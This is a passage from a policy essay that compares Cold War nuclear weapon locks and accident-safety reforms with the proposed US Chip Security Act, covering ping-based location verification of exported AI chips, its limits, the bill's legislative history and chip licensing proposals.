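Kennedy ordered the locks himself but delegated accident safety. In 1961 he made the Defense Department responsible for health and safety problems in the custody and storage of the weapons, and gave the AEC a subsidiary role.

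### What "one in a million" meant

For years designers routinely promised that the chance of a random component failure causing a premature nuclear detonation would not exceed one in a million. Walske noticed in 1967 that nobody had specified whether this meant per weapon, per type of weapon, or per year for the whole stockpile.

Stevens sets out the reading that bothered him. Suppose the figure applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons. Multiplying the two gives

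10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,

or about a one in a hundred chance that some weapon in the stockpile would go off by accident. No politician could defend that. It turned out that Sandia's designers had meant one in a million per accident, which is a different promise and says nothing about the ordinary days when weapons sit in storage.

Walske consulted several Sandia engineers and issued new criteria on 14 March 1968, less than two months after Thule. They limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation caused by malfunctions in the warhead:

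| Situation | Maximum probability |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before launch | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per warhead over its lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions such as a fire or crash, before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 per warhead for each accident or exposure |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

With 10,000 weapons, the limit for normal conditions allows a total risk of one in 100,000 for the stockpile, which Stevens thought "probably an acceptable level of risk". Accidents added to that risk. More than a thousand weapons were involved in accidents or lesser incidents between 1950 and 1968. If each had counted as a full exposure, the limit for accidents would have allowed a total risk of about one in a thousand. Most of the incidents were minor, so the real allowance was smaller, but the comparison helps explain why the safety engineers concentrated on fires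 and crashes.

The Walske criteria had large gaps. They covered future bombs and warheads but required no changes to those already in service. They set no limit on the scattering of plutonium, which had happened in Spain and Greenland. Nobody could really check a figure of one in a billion. Stevens had watched contractors use elaborate diagrams of possible failures to produce even smaller probabilities, with no data behind them. His staff tried to work out every way that one electrical system could fail, using the wiring of an imaginary electric stove to keep the details unclassified. With Sandia's fastest scientific computer, they found far too many combinations to examine.

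### Making failure predictable

Stevens's group stopped trying to predict everything a damaged weapon might do and looked for a design in which most of it would not matter. Stevens wanted to be able to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave, and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. A team under Stan Spray had the basic idea by mid-1969, and Sandia briefed the Defense Department on it in late 1970. The approach, which engineers now call enhanced nuclear detonation safety, rests on three principles.

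- *Isolation*: a barrier that blocks electrical energy surrounds the parts that set off the detonators. The region inside is the exclusion region, and the only ways in are through the strong links.
- *Incompatibility*: the signal that operates a strong link must be unlike anything that a fire, a crash, lightning or faulty wiring could produce. Older bombs armed on a plain 28-volt current, which a damaged aircraft could easily supply by accident.
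- *Inoperability*: some part without which the weapon cannot detonate, called a weak link, must fail for good before the barrier or the strong links do.

Suppose a bomber burns on a runway. Stray current from the aircraft reaches the bomb but stops at the barrier, because it lacks the pattern needed to get through the strong links. If the fire gets hot enough, it will eventually destroy the barrier too, but by then it should have ruined the weak link, perhaps a capacitor that stores the charge for the detonators, leaving the weapon inoperable. Elliott says designers generally use two strong links of different construction, so that whatever defeats one is unlikely to defeat the other.

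While this work went on, Spray's colleagues were burning and crushing weapon parts to see what happened. They found that the plastic around printed circuit boards, normally an insulator, chars in a fire and begins to conduct, so current could jump between circuits that were designed to be separate. Engineers had tended to assume that fire would break circuits and so make a bomb harmless. One of the faulty boards came from the warhead for the Walleye glide bomb, which had just gone into production. Sandia's managers stopped production, recalled the five or so finished units and fitted fuses.

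Another dispute arose in 1972 over Safeguard, the Army's system of nuclear-armed missiles for shooting down incoming warheads. An Army safety committee had found the design unsafe in accidents, and the Army's project office took its objections to Walske. The Army's briefer presented a limit for the whole weapon that was weaker than the one in a million Walske had set. Walske asked whether the Army could support even that number, and nobody answered until Stevens said that hardware in a fire was unpredictable. The chairman of the safety committee then said that his committee did not recognize the numerical standards. Walske ordered a new technical assessment. One of Stevens's staff found that a single electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of the Sprint missile, and the project fixed the problem before deployment.

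Enhanced detonation safety addresses only accidental nuclear explosions. To keep accidents from scattering plutonium, the laboratories also developed insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by impact or fire but weighs more for the same effect. In the 1980s safety experts wanted it in the W88 warhead for the Trident submarine missile. Burr writes that the Navy overruled them because the extra weight would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads per missile.

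### The Fowler letter

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and read through the accident reports. He was an unlikely campaigner for safety. Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Sandia, had been complaining since 1965 that the laboratory put far more people on making weapons reliable than on making them safe. Donald Cotter, who had built the first model of the PAL with Agnew, withdrew Brumleve's first memorandum and told him to support his views with specific cases. Brumleve wrote a longer version, but Peurifoy, who was then his department manager, refused to approve it for publication.

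By the end of 1973 Peurifoy had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk. SAC kept some of them on fueled bombers parked beside runways, ready to take off at short notice. He wanted to fit the older types with the new safety parts. Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal in February 1974, and by Stevens's account their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two vice-presidents argued that it would amount to admitting that Sandia's designs had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. Major General Ernest Graves, the AEC's director of military application, heard the proposal in April but took no action.

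Glenn Fowler, the vice-president above Peurifoy, then put the matter in a letter to Graves dated 15 November 1974. He recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next ten years and replace four more with safer ones already planned. In the meantime, he wrote, somebody should tell the secretary of defence about the risk, and aircraft should stand alert with these weapons only where it was "absolutely required for national security reasons".

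The letter went to Cotter, who had left Sandia and now held Walske's old job at the Pentagon. He and Graves came to see the evidence, and Spray showed them circuit boards and other parts from fires and crushing tests, in what became known as the burned-board briefing. Stevens writes that both men reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason". According to Burr, drawing on Schlosser's sources, Cotter replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." The narrator of Sandia's official film says only that Cotter found the briefing sobering.

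Cotter championed the PAL, but he would not accept that weapons already on alert, some of which he had presumably helped to build, were unsafe. His case weakens the assumption that people who care about control will also care about accidents. He did not oppose safety features as such, however. Soon after the briefing, his executive secretary, Colonel Dick Brodie, moved to make insensitive explosive compulsory in the B77, the only new bomb then in development.

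### Sixteen years of briefings

The Pentagon agreed to a joint study of the whole stockpile, which began in May 1975. Stevens says the official response was mostly delay, though he admired the technical work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran their own review at the same time. It was supposed to cover safety, security, command and control, but it concentrated on use control. The Chiefs left nuclear detonation to the joint study and did nothing significant about plutonium. They may have been more interested in control, or this may just have been a sensible division of labour. They never gave Sandia the results of their review.

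Peurifoy refused to sign the release of any new bomb or warhead that lacked the safety parts, and the first bomb designed with them, a version of the B61, entered the stockpile in 1976. He had no such power over the old weapons. His group briefed anyone who would come, about 2,200 people by mid-1985, some 800 of them from outside Sandia. In 1979 the Pentagon accepted some of the refits, provided they took no money from new weapons. Work on the B28, the type of bomb in the Palomares and Thule crashes, started in 1984 and stopped a year later when the funds ran out.

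In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, told senators in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

The breakthrough came from a review of safety management at the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's weapons work. Gordon Moe, a consultant and former Sandia engineer, chaired it. In 1988 Moe used the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert, as his main example of neglect. Fowler's letter had named its warhead fourteen years earlier. Officials in both departments put off dealing with Moe's report. Then Senator John Glenn visited Sandia on 26 April 1989 while campaigning in New Mexico for a colleague. He asked Peurifoy whether James Watkins, the new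 energy secretary, knew about any of this. Watkins did not know, and Glenn was about to travel with him.

After hearing Moe's briefing, Watkins took the matter to Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and more studies followed. In the spring of 1990 members of Congress questioned the laboratory directors about the missile, and on 25 May the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep it on alert. Cheney took it off alert temporarily in June and permanently in December. Stevens attributes the change to perseverance, luck and a leak to the press, and dismisses the idea that the laboratory directors caused it. Moe had upset people in the military, who were his firm's customers, and he left the firm.

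### Does framing explain the difference in speed?

A wider comparison undermines the idea that proposals to control others win support faster than proposals to prevent accidents, though these two campaigns alone might suggest it. The locks for Europe, which were a way to control allies, took about four years. Peurifoy and Fowler needed sixteen years for their proposal, which was meant to avoid accidents.

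| Change | Under discussion from | Done | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on weapons in Europe | Late 1960 | Mostly 1964, by the plan | About 4 years |
| Minuteman unlock code held outside the launch centre | 1963 or before | 1977 | At least 14 years |
| Locks on SAC's bombs | Early 1960s | About 1980 | Almost 20 years |
| Enhanced detonation safety in new bombs | 1969 | 1976 | 7 years |
| Older air-delivered weapons retired, refitted or taken off alert | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

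Getting locks onto SAC's own bombs took longer than Peurifoy's whole campaign for accident safety, even though the locks were purely a means of controlling use. The control framing worked quickly when the locks mainly constrained an ally. When they constrained American bomber crews, critics objected, as they later did to accident safety, that the locks would get in the way and that nothing was wrong. Safety features went into new weapons fairly quickly. So whether a mechanism was presented as control or safety can't be the main cause of the delay, though the control framing may have mattered at the start, when it brought in the Joint Committee.

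Cost explains some of the remaining delay. The White House budget office estimated $360 million for refitting SAC's two most widely used bombs, several times the cost of the whole European lock programme even after adjusting for inflation. The Defense Nuclear Agency warned that refits would probably reduce the budget for future weapons. But Fowler had also asked for the doubtful weapons to be kept off alert wherever possible, which needed no new hardware. The Pentagon could have done that in 1975 for almost no money, though it would have reduced readiness. It resisted for fifteen years, so cost can't fully explain the delay.

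The availability of hardware explains less of why accident safety took longer. Agnew benefited from a switch that Sandia had already invented, but by 1974 Peurifoy's engineers had their own devices, strong links and weak links, and within two years these were in a production bomb. The hard part was installing them in old bombs and old aircraft.

Political sponsorship fits the timing much better. The Joint Committee backed the locks. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, and Stevens lists the loss of this "watchdog and advocate" among the likely reasons safety oversight decayed in the late 1970s. Peurifoy had no comparable sponsor until Glenn. Once a senator, an energy secretary and the armed services committees took an interest in essentially the same warning that Graves had heard in 1974, the SRAM-A was off alert in little more than a year.

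Kennedy took up the locks himself, whereas Fowler's warning got no further than officials well below the president. Moe, who worked on nuclear weapons for the White House in the early 1970s, later recalled that nobody had raised the matter with him. In 1989 Pentagon staff resisted even mentioning the SRAM-A in the annual safety report to the president. Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's book, put much of the blame on secrecy, which kept presidents and defence secretaries from knowing how large the dangers were. Framing may also have had an indirect effect, because the danger of a foreign pilot taking off with a hydrogen bomb is much easier to explain to a president than the danger of a charred circuit board.

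Ownership probably matters most in explaining the gap between new and old weapons. The services could not have a new bomb without Peurifoy's signature, but they already owned the deployed ones. Kennedy did have locks put into weapons that troops already held, but it took a president to do that. By 1990 the services also had less to lose, because the Cold War was ending. In September 1991 President Bush took all the bombers off alert.

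There are too few cases, with too many differences between them, to tell how much each factor contributed. The control framing seems to have won a powerful sponsor for the locks in Europe because it was about controlling foreigners, and it seems to have given accident safety no help for more than a decade afterwards.

Peurifoy engineered one exception. The Air Force would accept new safety devices as long as it did not have to modify aircraft, give crews extra work or spend its own money. These conditions were a serious obstacle, because a strong link in a bomb is useless unless the aircraft can send it the right signal. When SAC finally agreed to locks, its bombers needed new cockpit control boxes for entering the codes, and Sandia had the contract to make them. Peurifoy quietly had a generator for the safety signal put into the same boxes, so the bombers got part of an accident safety system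 along with the use control equipment SAC had ordered.

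## Tracking exported AI chips: the Chip Security Act

Peurifoy got a safety component onto American bombers by hiding it in control equipment that SAC had ordered anyway. Some supporters of the Chip Security Act may hope to do something similar. The bill would have the Commerce Department require checks on whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere they are not allowed. Its sponsors in Congress want to stop smuggling to China, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns for it on the same grounds. This is the clearest current case of a safety organisation pitching a safeguard as a means of control. As of 5 December 2026, the bill was not law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

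### The Action Fund's case

On its campaign page, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warns that the Chinese military uses American chips, that smugglers move them to China in bulk, and that the United States could lose its lead in AI. It compares selling the chips to selling F-35 fighters. It also cites a case involving hypersonic missiles, in which an American company paid $140 million. That case concerned chip software, so checking the location of chips would probably not have caught it.

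The Action Fund's economic argument is more detailed. By its figures, the United States controls 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 percent. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can produce only 200,000 a year. Chinese buyers wanted about 1.8 million H20s, a single model from Nvidia, the American company whose chips are at the centre of the dispute. The Action Fund adds that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American firms, which could use it to spread AI through the economy and extend the American lead.

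The page doesn't mention accidents or misalignment. The only American company it criticises is Nvidia, for playing down the smuggling and the danger of its sales. It presents American AI developers as deserving more chips and attaches no conditions. A safety organisation might be expected to attach some, since a misaligned model could also be trained in an American data centre. The closest the page comes to a wider concern is a banner above the text, apparently for a separate proposal, about preventing "catastrophic escalation".

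Supporters can be more direct when they write for each other. Rehman, who also publicised a London march against AI extinction, complained on the forum LessWrong that some of the bill's deadlines were longer than Rehman expected the world to have left. If the first checks arrived only in December 2027, Rehman wrote, "I don't know if we'd survive." The Action Fund's page does not give this fear of extinction as a reason to support the bill.

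The Action Fund also argues that tracking would let American companies sell more chips. At present, it says, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can either impose broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese alternatives, or approve more exports and lose chips to smugglers. If officials could check where the chips went, they could approve more sales with less risk. General Stevenson liked the coded lock for nearly the same reason: it would let him disperse his weapons. If a government adopts chip tracking for this reason, more powerful chips could end up in more countries than before, though the government would have a better idea of where they were.

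### Who else supports the bill, and why

The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party traces the bill to its own report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The committee concluded that DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips, according to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026). Senator Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025. The record of the House version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists Representative Bill Huizenga and seven original co-sponsors. The eight were evenly split between Republicans and Democrats.

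The Action Fund was founded out of concern about extinction, but lobbyists with no particular interest in AI safety make the same case for the bill. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, told members of Congress in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the bill was critical national security legislation. In its endorsement, FDD Action (2026) said that better enforcement of export controls would make it harder for China and other adversaries to get the most advanced American technology.

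The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told officials to explore location verification, and Huizenga has since presented his bill as a way to carry out that plan. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave his reasons for supporting the bill in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). He said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race," and wanted confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

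Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, also supports the bill, though she wants to "rein in unlimited development" of AI and promises to fight for that in the next Congress. She set that goal aside in her opening statement, saying she had not met a single American, whatever their view of AI regulation, who would let the Chinese military use American AI against them (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

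Her remark is probably the best argument for the control framing. Members who would never agree on rules for American laboratories can agree about China. But their agreement may not extend beyond China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, told the same hearing that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner and that losing it was "not an option". A senator who supports chip tracking to win that race has a motive to oppose any later measure that slows American developers.

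### How many chips smugglers move

AI chip designers often don't sell directly to users. Jacob Feldgoise, who has studied the trade at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that a smuggler can step in at each sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that smugglers commonly use a shell company in Malaysia or another third country. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment might hold anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000.

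Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary widely. AI Frontiers put the number at tens of thousands a year. The Action Fund estimates 140,000 for 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, but gives no range. Tavenner cites one estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough to build one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If the last two figures are both right, smugglers moved about 310,000 chips in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. But the figures may have been produced by different methods, so the apparent increase may not be real.

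Nobody can count these chips directly. American indictments and investigative journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models from those reports, but they had to assume how much smuggling has escaped detection. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether the hidden share is 50 or 90 percent. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if half is hidden, and ten times if 90 percent is.

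### How a ping limits the distance

The most discussed way of finding a chip is ping-based location verification, which measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far the chip can be from the sender. Satellite positioning works badly for this purpose because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

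Suppose an exporter says a chip is in a data centre in Singapore. The check needs a trusted computer, called a landmark server, at a known location nearby.

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key. Because the number was new, nobody can have recorded the answer beforehand.
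4. The landmark works out the greatest distance from which a reply could have arrived in that time.

The signal has to travel there and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, or 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 3 milliseconds,

distance ≤ 300 km per ms × 3 ms ÷ 2 = 450 km.

The *New York Times* found vendors openly selling controlled Nvidia chips in Shenzhen, a Chinese city about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A signal from Singapore would need at least 17 milliseconds to get to Shenzhen and back, so a chip that answers in 3 milliseconds is not there.

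The real distance is usually well under the limit, because light travels through optical fibre at only about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. The calculation deliberately ignores these factors and assumes the highest possible speed, so that nobody can cheat with a faster cable. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one might mean either a smuggled chip or a congested network.

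A single landmark can only place a chip somewhere within a circle. A 450-kilometre radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and a good part of Sumatra. Adding landmarks in other places narrows the area, since the chip must be inside every circle. Even then, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so a ping might not show whether a chip is in Singapore or in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. This matters little for checking whether a chip has gone to mainland China, but it matters a good deal for checking that a chip is in the one building named in its licence.

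The system looks cheap. IAPS estimated that it would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It thought the firmware update for the chips might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so the landmarks might not need new machines. These sums are tiny compared with the billions of dollars' worth of chips that smugglers are thought to move each year, but they exclude the cost of investigators to follow up the leads.

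### What a ping cannot show

A ping shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Scott complained at the December hearing that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. All of those chips could pass a location check. A ping also doesn't show what a chip is doing, so it can't be used to tell a weather forecast from the training of a dangerous model.

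A determined smuggler could also get around the check, because it only limits how far away the device holding the chip's secret key can be. Someone who copied the key from a chip in Shenzhen could load it into a computer in Singapore, and that computer would respond on time. Extracting a key from a modern chip is difficult, but Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

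A cruder way to evade tracking is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The version of the bill that the House committee approved would require that BIS be notified whenever a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted. That notice would at least give investigators a reason to ask questions, though the shell company might no longer exist by then.

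A location check has no key holder, so power lies with whoever receives the information and can act on it, first the company and then BIS. The bill would give BIS better leads but no more people to pursue them, so the benefit depends partly on BIS's budget.

Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET compared pings with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some were also weak on verifiability or accuracy.

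They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions and calculated how many diverted chips each method would find for the money. Physical inspections did not beat pings in any scenario. This is good evidence about which method to buy first, but weaker evidence about how much smuggling either would prevent. Feldgoise said the deterrent effect was unknowable. He recommended pings supplemented by inspections, with the modest aim of generating leads and making smuggling more expensive.

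### How the text changed

The first version of the bill, *Chip Security Act 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement location verification". Two months later, a draft substitute, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), changed "180 days" to "one year" and "outfitted with" to "secured by". The change to "secured by" matters because a company can secure a chip by inspecting it periodically, without building anything into it. By late August 2025, an amendment from Huizenga (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required only a mechanism that "permits" location verification.

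The committee's version of March 2026 went further in the same direction. Rehman quotes much of it and compares its deadlines with the original:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Enable reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted |
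| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| What follows the assessment | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them, within two more years |
| Chips covered | Those exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country | The same |

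If Commerce used all the time allowed, stronger mechanisms might arrive four years after the bill became law. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines, and notes that they are upper limits, so a determined Commerce Secretary could move faster.

The March text also lists on-site audits and inventories among the acceptable mechanisms, and lets Commerce choose among them. Audits are useful because a data centre cut off from the internet for security can't answer a ping. But the bill calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. A company's own attestation might also be enough, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Commerce could therefore satisfy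 the law with methods that CSET found too weak, or it could insist on pings.

A further revision, dated 28 June 2026, replaced the requirement to verify "to the maximum extent practicable" with one to verify "to the extent consistent with" another condition (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This appears to soften the duty further.

Every version of the bill applies only to chips that leave the United States or move around abroad. It would cover chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia, but not those in the same company's data centre in Virginia. Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". When Kennedy's advisers faced a similar question in 1962, he chose to put locks on American forces' weapons as well as those meant for allies. No sponsor of the Chip Security Act seems to have proposed covering chips that stay in the United States.

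### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for the bill on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment gave the effort new urgency.

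After a unanimous committee vote, supporters of the Chip Security Act looked for a way to get it through Congress. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach it and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces and has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

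Scott, whose Banking Committee oversees export controls in the Senate, was the last lawmaker whose approval the deal needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. He first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote the next day that Congress might release the final package within days. Both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it. The chip provisions could also change or drop out, as the similar GAIN AI Act did a year earlier after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

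Passing chip tracking as part of the defence bill suits its framing as a way to control China. A measure about China fits among provisions on troops and missiles, and members of Congress who vote against the bill have to explain a vote against the armed forces. A rule on how American AI laboratories test their models would look out of place there.

### What the industry said, and what it did

The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies wrote to the committee in July 2025. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome", asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, and warned that the bill might cost too much without achieving its goals. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design usually take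 two to three years.

The bill's supporters replied that it requires no new chip design. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, found in Nvidia's documentation that its processors already contain the necessary encryption key. IAPS thought the work might take as little as six months.

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, has since said that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia representatives in private, they reacted, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reported the remark from his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked. Foster wants his bill to pass, so his word alone would not settle the matter.

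Nvidia's own conduct supports him, however, because it's hard for the company to call a requirement infeasible while imposing much of it on its own customers. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software assesses location from server data and communication delays.

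Nvidia did not give a start date or explain what would happen to a customer who refused. According to Voltgrid News, the signed identity reports work only on Nvidia's recent Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Many of the chips smugglers already have are older, and the Chip Security Act would not cover them either.

The industry's better objection is that tracking could make foreign buyers distrust American chips. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, apparently in response to the bill. Nvidia answered that its chips contain no "kill switches", and neither the bill nor a ping requires one. But a foreign government might still not want its economy to depend on hardware that reports to the US government, and it could turn to Huawei instead. If enough buyers switched, American officials would be able to locate a smaller share of the world's chips. Huawei's chips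 are much worse than Nvidia's and too few to meet demand, which limits the danger for now.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Taiwan in 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." But on 3 December 2026 he told Scott before the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not whether the estimate of 140,000 chips a year is right.

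### When Washington sells the chips itself

The case for tracking assumes that the American government wants to keep powerful chips out of China, which has been only partly true for much of the bill's life. Roll Call (2026) reported that in January 2026 the administration was planning to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell. Faisal reports that the government still allows it into China case by case, although Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed version, and that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

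In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would for much longer. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, thought the White House was putting more weight on American firms' market share.

Legal sales change the mechanism's purpose from keeping computing power away from a rival to making sure that the rival gets it with permission. When every chip of a given type is banned from China, finding one there proves a violation. Once the government licenses some of them, an H200 in Shenzhen might be there lawfully, so the investigator has to compare that particular chip with its licence. A ping can support this because the reply identifies the chip.

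Licensing decisions could therefore affect Chinese laboratories' computing power more than smuggling does. If Washington licensed half a million H200s, it would send China more chips than smugglers are estimated to have sent in 2024 and 2025 combined, and all of them would pass their location checks. Wiesner's locks similarly enforced whatever policy the code holders adopted, including a loose one.

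Congress is now trying to tighten the export policy too. The AI Overwatch Act, one of two measures moving through Congress with the Chip Security Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also targets remote access from overseas data centres, which pings can't detect. The third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. If all three became law, location checks would again support a policy of keeping advanced chips from China, at least until the 18 months ended.

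### What safety gets out of it

Some safety value would remain even if the sponsors care only about China. An agreement between companies or governments to limit very large training runs would first need a way to find the chips. The committee's version of the bill allows, but does not require, Commerce to record where each advanced chip goes after export and who uses it. Rehman argues that such records could be very useful for verifying a later treaty and wants them to be compulsory. A sponsor interested only in smuggling has less reason to insist on that requirement.

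Experience with the technology may be more useful than the location records. Chips that can prove their identity, a network of trusted landmarks and officials who know how to follow up a missing reply would all have uses beyond catching smugglers. Nvidia has little reason to build different chips for American buyers, so the same feature would probably be present but unused in American data centres. A later Congress could require its use there without waiting for new hardware.

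But the register would miss the chips that matter most for many safety purposes. If the Action Fund is right that the United States controls three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and if most of that is on American soil, a list of exported chips would leave out most of that capacity. A Chinese negotiator would want to inspect the chips missing from the list. Beijing might also distrust any system that Washington first built to enforce export controls. And an agreement about training would have to establish what the chips were doing, which a ping doesn't show.

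Another, more immediate argument is that keeping chips from Chinese laboratories gives American developers more time to be careful. This works only if they use the time that way. The bill does not require or encourage this, and the Action Fund's page recommends using the lead to deploy more AI.

The bill may be a first step. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that in the new year he intends to introduce a stricter bill that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect.

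## AI chips that need permission to run

Foster's planned bill would go further than a ping by making a chip's use depend on a licence. Of the AI proposals, licensing is technically the closest to the PAL, because the equipment won't work without something only an outside key holder can supply. It is stricter in one respect, because permission to run a chip expires and the owner has to keep asking for more, while the locks Kennedy ordered put no further limit on a pilot once a custodian had opened them.

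The permission has to expire because an owner could shield a chip from any "off" signal but would find it much harder to fake a new licence. Researchers call the licensing "offline" because the chip itself needs no internet connection. The owner can obtain the licence as a file and load it by hand.

### Licence, meter and counter

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) presented the idea to Washington mainly as a way to enforce export controls. In its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), either the manufacturer or a regulator holds the key, and a chip that breaks the terms of its export stops working. To reward companies that build the feature, the report proposes that the Commerce Department could promise them access to foreign markets, for instance by refusing fewer sales to lower-risk customers in China. As with chip tracking, part of the appeal is that companies could sell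 more chips.

James Petrie, the specialist who found the encryption key in Nvidia's documentation, proposed a minimal version that might work on chips already sold. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes it roughly as follows.

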